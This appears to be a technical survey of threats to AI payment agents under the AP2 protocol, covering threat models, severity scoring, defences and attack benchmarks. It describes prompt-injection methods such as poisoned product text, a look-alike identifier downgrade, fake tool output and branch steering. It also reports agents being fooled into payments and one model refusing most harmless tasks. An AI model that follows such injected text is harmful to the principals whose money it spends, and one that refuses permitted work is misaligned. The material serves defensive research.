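- Assets are the things worth protecting, including the principal's money, the card details, the signing key and the principal's chance of getting a decent camera.
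- Actors are the people who might cause harm, such as a seller, a competitor, a software supplier or even the principal.
- Entry points are the places where an actor can influence the system, such as a product page, a tool's reply or a software update.
- Trust assumptions are the things the developers take for granted, for example that nobody can forge a signature.
- Goals are what an actor wants, such as a sale, a second payment or a customer's card details.

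Trust assumptions need particular care because each one removes threats from the analysis. Aviv and colleagues make three in their model of AP2: the cryptography is sound, every implementation follows the protocol's rules for signed messages, and no language model runs the trusted surface that shows mandates to the principal. If a company later adds a model to that surface to summarise mandates in friendlier words, the third assumption becomes false and the threat model no longer covers what the principal sees.

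### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP lists

Analysts usually start from a framework, and the choice affects what they find. STRIDE, an established method for ordinary software, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst checks each component and data flow for all six. In a purchase, this can reveal a forged mandate, a price altered in transit or a buyer who denies having approved an order. STRIDE is less suited to the false sentence about the $32 camera, because the seller doesn't forge anything or alter anything in transit. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* traces the difficulty to the agent, which is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

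*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO specifically for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider community of agents. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and for ways a failure in one could spread to another. A second version, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership*, has ten layers. The original seven describe software, so an analyst could cover them all without finding out how much a bad payment could cost, whether anyone could reverse it or who would bear the loss.

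*Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, October 2025) applied both STRIDE and MAESTRO to AP2's first version. The STRIDE analysis lists six threats, from forged signatures to a flood of bad mandates. The MAESTRO analysis adds others, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and false alarms that exhaust human reviewers. Neither analysis lists the reuse of a signed mandate, a weakness that Lan and colleagues found in the same version of AP2 four months later. Replay would fit into either framework, so using one doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of every important threat.

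OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, has two lists for agents. One, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. These entries cover much of goal injection and authority escalation, but no entry is devoted to replay or failed settlement. The incidents it cites come from general-purpose agents. In EchoLeak, for instance, hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

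The other list accompanies a scoring system, and OWASP orders it by how severe experts judge each risk to be. Goal manipulation is last of ten on that list, while goal hijack is first on the first list. A developer working down from the top would start with a different risk depending on which list they picked. Both lists are more useful for checking whether a threat model has left something out than for deciding where to start.

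### The 48 threats to AP2

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a much more detailed model of AP2, built with MAESTRO. For each threat, they recorded who carries it out, where, with what access, in which kind of deployment and for what goal. The four actors are users, merchants, developers or operators, and outside attackers. The eleven attack surfaces are seven parties or systems (such as the shopping agent and the trusted surface), two communication channels, the signed records, and outside information such as catalogues.

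The list of actors includes users because a threat model that only protects the agent's principal would miss fraud committed by the principal. In one demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent. AP2's sample code lets the agent attach risk data to a payment without signing it, so the fraudster adds a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The credential provider releases the payment token, and the processor skips the one-time code that would have stopped the fraud.

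Aviv and colleagues also divide a purchase into five phases: setting up identities and keys, assembling the cart, authorising the purchase, checking the mandates and paying, and keeping records. If the principal is absent, authorisation comes before the cart is assembled, so product text can influence the purchase after the principal last reviews it.

They group the 48 threats by what the attacker corrupts, because threats of the same kind tend to need similar repairs:

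| Family | What the attacker corrupts | Threats | Threats rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The information that shapes a mandate | 10 | Poisoned context before signing; manipulated tool arguments |
| Authority spoofing | The link between an action and whoever authorised it | 9 | A tool call accepted from the wrong role |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | The software, directories and connections that the parties rely on | 13 | A weakened sub-agent prompt; a downgrade to AP2's first version; a look-alike tool |
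| State-binding failures | The record of what the parties have approved, changed or used | 9 | False risk data |
| Accountability failures | The evidence of who was responsible | 7 | Mixed-up data from different merchants |

Semantic manipulation roughly matches goal injection, authority spoofing overlaps with authority escalation, and replay is a state-binding failure. A threat model limited to goal injection, authority escalation and replay would leave out the supply-chain and accountability families, which contain 20 of the 48 threats and half of those rated high.

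The downgrade attack can succeed before there is anything to sign. When the shopping agent looks up a merchant, an attacker answers first with a false description of the merchant's service. In it, the identifier for AP2 has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that accepts near matches then connects to a service that supports only AP2's first version. Every later signature is valid, but the purchase lacks the replay protections that version 0.2 added.

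Aviv and colleagues tested whether STRIDE would have found the 48 threats in their catalogue. They gave descriptions of AP2 to STRIDE-GPT, a tool that runs STRIDE analyses with a language model, and used another model to compare the results with the catalogue. STRIDE-GPT found 19 of the threats in full and 13 in part. It missed only one of the nine authority-spoofing threats, but four of the ten semantic threats and four of the seven accountability threats. All 124 threat descriptions it produced matched something in the catalogue.

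This is reasonable evidence that the catalogue is broader than a quick STRIDE analysis, but not that it is complete, since both could miss the same threat. The tool ran only once per type of deployment, and a human analyst using STRIDE might have found more.

### When agents share a tool server

AP2 specifies what the parties must sign and check, but it leaves companies to decide how to connect their agents and tools. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five architectures. They count a new one only if it creates a threat that none of the others has:

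| Architecture | New source of risk |
|---|---|
| One agent for the buyer and one for the merchant | The baseline: hostile text and data reach an agent through messages and searches |
| The same, with a separate tool server for each side | A tampered tool can mislead the agent that uses it |
| Several sub-agents on each side | One bad sub-agent can mislead the others |
| A marketplace in front of many sellers | The mandate may name the marketplace and not the seller |
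| One tool server for both sides | One compromised server can affect both sides of a purchase |

Suppose the buyer's and merchant's agents use separate tool servers. An attacker who controls the merchant's server can make it report the wrong price, but the buyer's agent can still compare that price with one from its own tools. If both agents use the same server, the attacker can give them the same wrong price, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. The server may also hold cart details and transaction identifiers for both sides, so information can leak from one to the other. The attack in which a competitor posed as another role needed a shared server, so it couldn't happen in the baseline architecture, which has no tool server.

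The architecture also affects how easily developers can find a weakness. The scanner missed poisoned context in the system with several sub-agents, but two of its three detection methods found it in every run when the agents shared a tool server, and one found it in every run in the marketplace. A company can't assume that AP2 is safe in its own set-up just because another company's deployment passed the same scan.

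### How a threat gets a score of 7.2

Aviv and colleagues ranked the threats with version 0.5 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines two scores from 0 to 10. The base score comes from CVSS, the usual system for rating software flaws, and reflects how easy an attack is and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The agentic score is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1.

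For poisoned context, the base score is 8.3. An attacker can act over the internet without special access, and the attack seriously damages the integrity of the purchase. The agentic factors are:

| Factor | Rating |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents | 0.5 each |
| Unpredictability, planning, sensitivity to context, opacity | 1 each |
| Self-modification | 0 |
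| **Total** | **6.5** |

The final score is the average of the two, multiplied by 0.97 because a working demonstration exists but attacks in real use are not yet known:

*(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.178*, which rounds to 7.2.

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, so this threat barely qualifies as high. Aviv and colleagues scored and ranked the threats as they would be without any defences.

Replay has a higher base score of 8.9. If a single agent reuses a mandate, the agentic score is 4.0 and the final score is 6.3. If several agents use the same mandate at once, the rating for contact with other agents rises from 0 to 1, which raises the agentic score to 5.0 and the final score to 6.7.

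Both replay scores are medium, even though replay is the more serious flaw by the conventional measure. Its average is lower because replay doesn't depend on fooling a language model, so it gets no points for unpredictability. For the same reason, a flaw with a base score of 8.9 and no agentic features would score only 4.3 overall. OWASP says it deliberately chose equal weighting to treat the technical flaw and its agentic context as equally important, so the average reflects that choice as well as the danger of the flaw.

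OWASP dropped the average in version 0.8. The base score is now a minimum, and the agentic factors fill part of the gap between it and 10:

*score = base + (10 − base) × (sum of factors / 10) × 0.97*

This changes the results considerably. One of the ten factors also differs in version 0.8, so the last column below is only a rough recalculation using the old ratings. The severity bands would be the same whatever rating the new factor received.

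| Threat | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned context | 7.2, high | 9.4, critical |
| Replay by one agent | 6.3, medium | 9.3, critical |
| Replay across several agents | 6.7, medium | 9.4, critical |

The finding that eight of the 48 threats are rated high therefore depends heavily on the older formula. A company that used that formula to decide what to fix first might put off replay, but under the newer formula replay would be as urgent as poisoned context.

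OWASP now also warns that the scores only show an order. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. By that standard, the rise from 6.3 to 6.7 shouldn't change priorities.

None of these numbers measures financial loss, so a replayed one-cent payment and a replayed $50,000 payment can get the same score. A threat model for an agent that pays should also state the largest possible single loss, how often an attacker could repeat the attack, and whether anyone could reverse the payment.

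### Would other experts give the same scores?

One person assigned the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight others from universities and companies to score a sample of 25 threats. Each participant rated the components of the base score and the ten agentic factors for 15 of the threats, without seeing the final score. Their ratings produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

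Agreement between the participants was also high, but how high depends on the statistic. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 out of 1. Krippendorff's alpha, which falls more when most ratings are in the same band, was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98. That interval is wide because 25 threats are too few to settle how reliable the method is.

The medium band is also wide enough to hide disagreements. Under version 0.5, a threat is medium if its two scores add up to between 8.2 and 14.3, so two raters' totals could differ by six points and still fall in the same band. Even perfect agreement would show only that raters apply the rules consistently. To find out whether threats rated high cause larger losses than those rated medium, researchers would need reliable loss data, which doesn't yet exist.

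### Twelve paths from one layer to another

Mao and colleagues (April 2026) start from a different question: can a failure in one layer cause harm in another without setting off the second layer's own defences? They considered layers such as reasoning, tools, custody of keys, settlement and compliance, and arrived at twelve paths. For each path, they list works that they consider direct evidence, meaning an incident, a proof of concept or an experiment:

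| Path | What happens | Direct works listed | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text leads to a signed payment | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after a good decision | 3 | Immediate risk |
| Supply chain to integrity | A plugin with a hidden backdoor alters transactions | 2 | Immediate risk |
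| Prompt to key | Injected text gets past the protection around a signing key | 1 | Not ranked |
| Agent to market | Another party exploits a model's biases in a negotiation | 2 | Not ranked |
| Identity to market | Fake identities gain trust and manipulate a market | 1 | Not ranked |
| Oracle to position | Small errors in a data feed slowly distort a portfolio | 2 | Slow and hard to detect |
| Negotiation to compliance | Split payments stay below money-laundering thresholds | 1 | Slow and hard to detect |
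| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money from escrow | 2 | Slow; speculative in one passage |
| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in a model defeats a spending check | 1 | Speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in the rules enables money laundering | 1 | Speculative |

The counts overstate the evidence. The works listed for the path from oracle to position are about sentiment in analysts' reports and the analysis of company announcements. The only one listed for the path from negotiation to compliance is about e-commerce chatbots. For the path from collusion to escrow, Mao and colleagues list the documents that describe the escrow systems. These documents explain how evaluators work but don't demonstrate collusion. The sources may support the possibility of such paths, but their subjects don't suggest that anyone has carried out the attacks.

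Elsewhere, the ElizaOS attack by Patlan and colleagues and the Grok theft provide much stronger evidence for the path from prompt to transaction. The simulated markets of Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence for the path from agent to market.

The distinction between the two tool paths is useful because they need different checks. If a price tool falsely reports that the $32 camera is out of stock, the agent makes a bad decision, and a second source of stock data might expose the error. If the agent picks the right camera but the payment tool substitutes another payee, checking the stock data won't help, and someone has to compare the final payment with what the agent decided.

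Mao and colleagues also point out that agents can cause harm even when each one stays within its limits. If many trading agents use similar models, one false news story could lead them all to sell at once. No single agent's threat model would show this risk, so exchanges and regulators would have to look for it across the market.

### A threat model for the $50 camera

Suppose the principal approves open mandates to buy one camera for at most $50 from either of two shops, then leaves. The agent can use tools on a server that other merchants also use. It can also use a stablecoin wallet to buy a one-cent price history from a data service. The table has one row for each trust boundary, a place where information or authority passes between parties that shouldn't automatically trust each other.

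| Trust boundary | What could go wrong | Who could cause it | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and trusted surface | The mandate allows $80, or any payee | A merchant whose text influenced the draft, or a careless developer | The surface gets the $50 limit from the principal and compares it with the draft |
| Merchant directory and agent | The purchase moves to AP2's first version, and someone reuses the mandate | An outside attacker | The agent rejects near matches and older versions |
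| Product pages and agent | The agent buys a worthless camera for $49 | A seller, competitor or reviewer | The agent can check important claims elsewhere |
| Agent and shared tool server | A competitor's tool receives the transaction details | Another merchant on the server | Each tool name belongs to one known server |
| Agent and the two shops | The agent buys a $45 camera from each, for $90 in total | A seller, or a faulty agent | The credential provider notices that both orders use the same open mandates |
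| Merchant and payment processor | The principal pays $45 twice for one order | A dishonest merchant, or faulty retry software | The processor accepts each closed mandate only once |
| Wallet and data service | The wallet signs an unlimited allowance instead of a one-cent payment | A dishonest data service | The wallet refuses signatures that leave the payee, amount or end date open |
| Purchase records and a later dispute | Nobody can show which seller or text caused the purchase | A merchant or platform operator | Someone independent keeps the mandates, receipts and pages that the agent read |

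A misleading product page can cost the principal at most $50 if the shops and payment firms enforce the mandates. But the mandates don't cover the payment to the data service, so one bad signature there could expose the wallet's entire balance.

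## Which limits hold when the agent has been fooled?

AP2's security document assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so it accepts that a fooled agent may choose a bad camera. It relies on mandate checks to keep the worst financial result "strictly bounded".

When the principal isn't there to approve the finished cart, the bound comes from constraints, the limits that the principal has approved in the open mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight of them, and four matter most for the size of a loss:

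| Constraint | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | The number of payments |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive the money | How much they receive |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate | Who can receive the money |

Suppose a thief uses injected text to trick the agent into trying to send him $400. The agent can sign a closed mandate for that payment with its own key, but it can't alter the open mandate that the principal approved. The credential provider compares the two in a check that the injected text doesn't affect, and refuses the payment because the payee is wrong and the amount is too high.

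### A sample agent with no limits to enforce

This protection works only if somebody sets the constraints. Louck and colleagues found that in Google's sample code for AP2, the shopping agent for absent principals sets a payee list and an amount range, but the one for principals who are present creates both mandates with no constraints. AP2's checking code still runs, but it has no constraints to check, so it accepts any amount and any payee.

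An empty list makes some sense when a person approves the final cart. But that person sees only the cart the agent assembled. A developer who adapts this sample for unattended purchases could also easily leave the list empty.

To find out what the constraints would have caught, Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own checks to carts that false claims had corrupted in tests of 27 models:

| What the false claim changed | Carts | Result with the constraints filled in |
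|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
| The product, to a more expensive one | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

A payee list and a price limit therefore stop theft and overcharging, but not a bad choice within the limit. They also don't protect the payment-method lookup that a Vault Whisper attack exploits.

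### 4,371 attacks with and without a policy layer

Agents that don't use AP2 can get similar protection from a policy layer. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator writes rules for each role and a service called a policy decision point checks every tool call against them before it runs.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested such a layer with attacks from a public contest, in which participants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a bank's payment agent into paying a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke replayed the contest's 4,371 attacks on 14 models in a simulated bank, sending either the attacker's last message or the entire sequence. Every transfer the model requested went ahead in one condition, while a policy layer checked each transfer first in the other.

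Each attack came from one of five levels of the contest, and the replays kept that level's policy:

| Level | What the policy allows | Place in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | Excluded |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three recipients | Included |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one recipient, with a daily cap | Included |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one recipient, with an audit code | Included |
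| 5 | No payments | Reported separately |

Level 1 forbids no recipients, so it can't show whether the layer stops payments to forbidden ones. Its policy allows payments to strangers, and the layer let them through in 1,904 runs. The layer enforces whatever policy it receives, including a careless one. Level 5 is separate because its prompt tells the model to call the payment tool, so the model's attempts are weak evidence of whether an attacker fooled it.

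At Levels 2 to 4, the models made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs on their own and in none of 69,297 runs behind the policy layer. The totals differ because some combinations were incomplete, but the result is similar for the 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model and attack, with forbidden payments in 105 runs without the layer and none with it. The layer still let permitted payments through in 25,370 runs. It refused 187 of 25,640 requested transfers, 148 of them because of the recipient.

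Zero failures in a test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*.

With *n* = 69,297, the bound is 0.0043%. But the runs aren't independent, because one participant's messages could produce dozens of them, so Uchibeke prefers to count the 790 contest sessions behind them. By that count, the result is compatible with forbidden payments getting through in up to about 0.38% of sessions (3/790). With the models alone, forbidden payments got through in 24 of the 790 sessions (3%), and a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 payments.

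The bound applies to attackers like those in the contest. The zero follows largely from the design, since the experiment counts payments to recipients who aren't on the list, and the layer refuses those payments. The test mainly confirms that the code works and that the agent can't bypass it. It doesn't measure what happens when the list is wrong or an approved recipient is dishonest. It also doesn't show how often the layer would block honest customers, because every request came from an attack. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the layer, but has published the data so that others can recompute the results.

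One attack shows why the check should ignore the conversation. Participants wrote messages that imitated output from the bank's verification tool and said it had approved the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations at Level 2, these fake results led to 111 of the 113 forbidden payments and fooled seven models. The policy layer looked up the actual recipient and refused.

A spending limit blocks purchases that exceed it, whether they are useful or wasteful. In a test of agents buying online services, the spending policy in *APEX* (2026) reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the policy blocked those that would have exceeded the budget.

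One policy can also allow payments that another would block. *AESP* approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it. If a firm adds a broad policy for emergencies, a fooled agent can use it to make payments that the narrower policies would have blocked.

### Binding the purchase to the shop's listing

Louck and colleagues designed A-VIP to catch changes that a payee list and a ceiling can miss. It adds three bindings to AP2:

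- **Credential to session.** The agent requests a payment token with a session number, and the credential provider works out the customer from the login. Injected text can't name another customer because the request has no field for one. The token works once, for one merchant and one cart.
- **Cart to listing.** Software records each product and price that the shop displays. The signed cart must match that record, the quantity can't exceed the request, and the total must equal the sum of the items.
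- **Payee to seller.** The money must go to the merchant that displayed the product.

In the tests, the cart and payee bindings and the checks against reused mandates rejected all seven types of corrupted cart. These checks don't depend on the wording of the attack. The researchers tested the credential binding with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small simplified system. It found no way for one customer's payment details to reach another customer's agent. The whole defense adds roughly 20 milliseconds to a typical purchase.

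A-VIP also scans merchants' text for commands, but this part is much weaker. Language models that received the scanner's verdicts and tried again got 79% of the cart-changing commands past it.

The bindings need a trustworthy record of what the shop displayed. A-VIP assumes that an honest shopping agent makes this record, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code would have to save the listing directly from the shop's reply, because a fooled language model could write the same false price into both the record and the cart.

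Even with a perfect record, A-VIP can't block the purchase of the $49 camera. The shop displayed it at $49, the cart lists it at $49, and the money goes to that shop. One principal might want this camera, while another gets it because the agent believed a false claim about the $32 model. Their carts are identical, so a check that uses only the listing and the cart must accept both or refuse both. In the tests, the bindings accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims of this kind.

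For these cases, A-VIP prompts the principal to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one matching the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts because the attacks always promoted the more expensive product. It would miss a bad product that cost no more than the good one.

The rule also treats a stated budget as approval to spend up to that amount. Among 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was right, it interrupted all 16 that had no budget and none of the eight that had one. Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes the interruptions without reducing coverage. That can't be true of a bad product priced within the budget. For example, the principal who allowed $50 for a camera would get no warning about the one at $49.

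### Keeping the shop's text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts injected text at an earlier stage. It gives the job of planning to one language model and the job of reading untrusted text to another. For the camera, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the principal's request and a description of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that searches two shops, picks the best camera under $50 and orders it.
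2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the listings.
3. The reading model has no tools. It reads the listings and returns a value, such as the number of the best product.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy.

A command hidden in a listing, such as one to email the principal's card details to a stranger, fails because the program has no such step. A policy can also protect the values inside a planned step. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), injected text alters a recipient's address, and CaMeL can use the labels to detect the change.

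According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the reading model can change only the value of a variable. In shopping, however, that value may be the choice of product. If a listing falsely claims that the $32 camera is out of production, the reading model may return the $49 camera, and the program orders it as planned. The false claim could also determine which of two steps already in the program runs, such as buying a second camera if the first is unavailable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Branch steering doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, which covers only the set of possible steps.

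CaMeL is also slow, and agents complete fewer tasks with it:

| Source | What it measured | Cost of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *AttriGuard* (2026) | Average time per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 165.5 seconds, up from 11.5 |
| *AttriGuard* | Average time per task, Llama 3.3 70B | 105.4 seconds, up from 14.2 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Share of multi-step professional tasks completed, five models | 21.6 percentage points lower on average |
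| Peters-Gill and colleagues | The same, for the two strongest models | 13.4 percentage points lower on average |

Part of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any results, so the program may fail if a shop's reply has an unexpected format. Stronger models seem to handle this better.

Agents that operate a screen also need extra model calls. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running CaMeL's models cost $5.40 for 17 tasks with five attempts at each, or about 32 cents per task. That might be acceptable when an agent is buying a $50 camera, but not when it is buying a one-cent price history.

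Dividing the work among several agents can weaken CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL separately. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent read the injected text and a coordinating agent copied it into instructions for another agent. That agent's planning model then treated the text as a request from the user.

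The researchers closed this route by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded, but the share of professional tasks that agents completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Each model faced 949 attacks, and zero successes is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attacks were fixed and came from an existing benchmark, so the results don't show how well the system would resist an attacker who kept revising the text.

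*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) offers a faster alternative to CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and injected text substitutes another account. The tool and the amount are still correct, so a list of allowed tools would let the payment through. ToolFence records that the recipient must come from the bill, and ordinary code checks this before the payment. On one benchmark with the model Qwen3-max, it cut attack success from 21.2% to zero and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by two percentage points. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defense, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

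ToolFence gives up some certainty for this speed and flexibility. A language model translates the user's request into permissions, and another model can later add missing ones. The first model never sees untrusted text, but the second has to judge a proposal from an agent that may already be fooled. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate avoids this risk by keeping model output out of its rules.

### Training models to resist

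Training reduces how often an agent gets fooled, but it doesn't limit what a fooled agent can spend. It also tends to work better against old attacks than new ones. On a fixed benchmark, attacks on Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore injected commands, succeeded 2% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reached a 96% success rate by searching for wording that worked against the model.

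Newer models resist human attackers much better. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fall of 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

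This progress may not hold against automated attackers. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents that tried different wordings, checked how well each worked and shared their findings (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The strongest versions fooled models that had seemed robust, and every target became easier to fool as the attacking model improved. The researchers had switched off the defenses around the Gemini models, so the results apply to the models' trained resistance, not to complete products.

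Checks outside the model have held up better in similar tests, although the evidence is thinner. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to payments, because a known secret is easier to recognize than a bad purchase.

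*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a policy system that works outside the model. Attacks succeeded about 2% to 4% of the time, and adapting them to the defense didn't raise the rate. But the test used one weak attack on one weak model.

Training does have an advantage over fixed rules such as spending caps and bindings, because a model can learn to doubt a false statement. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the false stock claims in Louck and colleagues' tests. But models can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, possibly because the tasks resembled a security benchmark.

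A principal can combine the two approaches, using a resistant model to make bad purchases rarer and external limits to keep each one small.

### Why one model can score 0% and 65%

Published attack rates can differ enormously even for the same model. These are results for GPT-5.5 without added defenses:

| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark attacks, in Peters-Gill and colleagues | The agents carried out the attacker's goal | 0% |
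| Injections from real websites, unchanged, in Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++* | The agent gave the attacker's answer or took the attacker's action | 0.49% |
| The same injections, revised over up to 64 attempts | The same | 65.23% |
| The revised injections that required an action | The agent took the attacker's action | 28.52% |
| False stock claims, in Louck and colleagues | The model recommended the more expensive product | 41.1% |

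Attack success rises most when the attacker can revise the injected text. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and the original injections worked on 0.49% to 4% of them. When an injection failed, language models used the agent's response to rewrite it. After up to 64 attempts, the success rate was 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and 95.41% against Kimi K2. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap when defenses are in place. For a small Qwen model, the average attack success rate across several defenses rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

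Some of the increase comes from counting tasks instead of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 would be

*1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%*.

One study could report this as 1% and another as 47%. The 47% figure is more relevant when the attacker can easily test the text before publishing it, as a seller with access to the same model can, and the 1% figure when the attacker gets only one chance.

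The success of an attack also depends on the model. Without any defense, the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is secure. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the model also completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so the attacks may often have failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task.

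Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Of the revised injections, 40.57% of those meant to produce a false answer worked on Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7.9% of those that required an action did. The rate for actions is closer to the risk of an unauthorised payment, while the rate for false answers is relevant to an agent that recommends products. At Level 4 of APort Vault, models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, but the money went to a forbidden recipient in only 0.07%. Nearly all the other requests named the approved recipient, so counting them as successful attacks would be misleading.

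Kurakin and colleagues deliberately counted harmless actions, such as logging someone's vital signs when the user had asked for a tutoring session. A model may refuse a harmful command because it recognises the harm, even if it would follow an innocent-looking one from the same source. Their test therefore measures whether a model follows instructions from an untrusted source, not how often it would send that source money.

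### The worst loss under a $50 cap

A worst-case calculation doesn't need an attack rate. Assume the agent is completely fooled and spends as much as the enforced limits allow. If *c* is the cap on each payment, *n* the number of payments that go through, *B* the cumulative limit and *F* the available funds, the most it can spend is

*min(n × c, B, F)*.

Suppose the principal wants one camera for at most $50, approves two shops and has a card with a $2,000 limit. The result depends on which limits the payment firms or a policy layer actually enforce:

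| Limits enforced | Most the agent can spend | Who can receive the money |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | $2,000, in 40 payments | Anyone |
| $50 per payment, two approved shops | $2,000, in 40 payments | The two shops |
| $50 in total for each of the two shops | $100 | The two shops |
| $50 per payment, $50 in total | $50 | Anyone |
| $50 per payment, $50 in total, two approved shops | $50 | The two shops |

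A payee list stops an outside thief from receiving the money, and the principal may be able to return unwanted cameras to a real shop. But the list alone doesn't reduce the maximum, and it offers little protection if one of the approved shops is the attacker.

Setting a separate budget for each payee creates another risk, because every new payee increases the total the agent can spend. The payments company Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever somebody adds a payee to an agent's spending rule. This applies even if the new payee replaces an old one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

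In AP2, the amount range caps each payment. An open mandate for one camera should cover only one purchase, but payment firms don't have to refuse a second. The $50 bound therefore holds only if the credential provider or another payment firm enforces single use. For repeated purchases, the principal can set a recurrence limit and a budget. A mandate for up to $50 a month, with at most 12 payments, allows $600 in total unless the budget is lower.

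As with budgets that sub-agents share, the software that keeps the running total has to count payments still in progress. Otherwise two $50 payments that arrive together may both appear to fit within a $50 budget.

A limit can also fail if developers interpret its units differently. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount range in whole cents, so a $50 maximum is written as 5000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the budget, and its example budget is 1000.00. If one developer writes a $50 budget as 5000 and another developer's software reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $5,000.

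The mandates don't cover the agent's stablecoin wallet, so any loss from it comes on top of this. A tool such as Closure can restrict what each wallet signature allows, but the simplest limit is the wallet's balance. Even if every AP2 check works, the worst total loss is $51 if the principal loads the wallet with $1, and $550 if the principal loads it with $500.

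## What do human approval and fraud monitoring catch?

Spending limits let through any bad purchase that fits within them, such as the worthless camera at $49. A person can refuse that purchase before the money moves, and a fraud system can flag it during or after payment. How well either works depends largely on the information it gets.

### What an approver has to see

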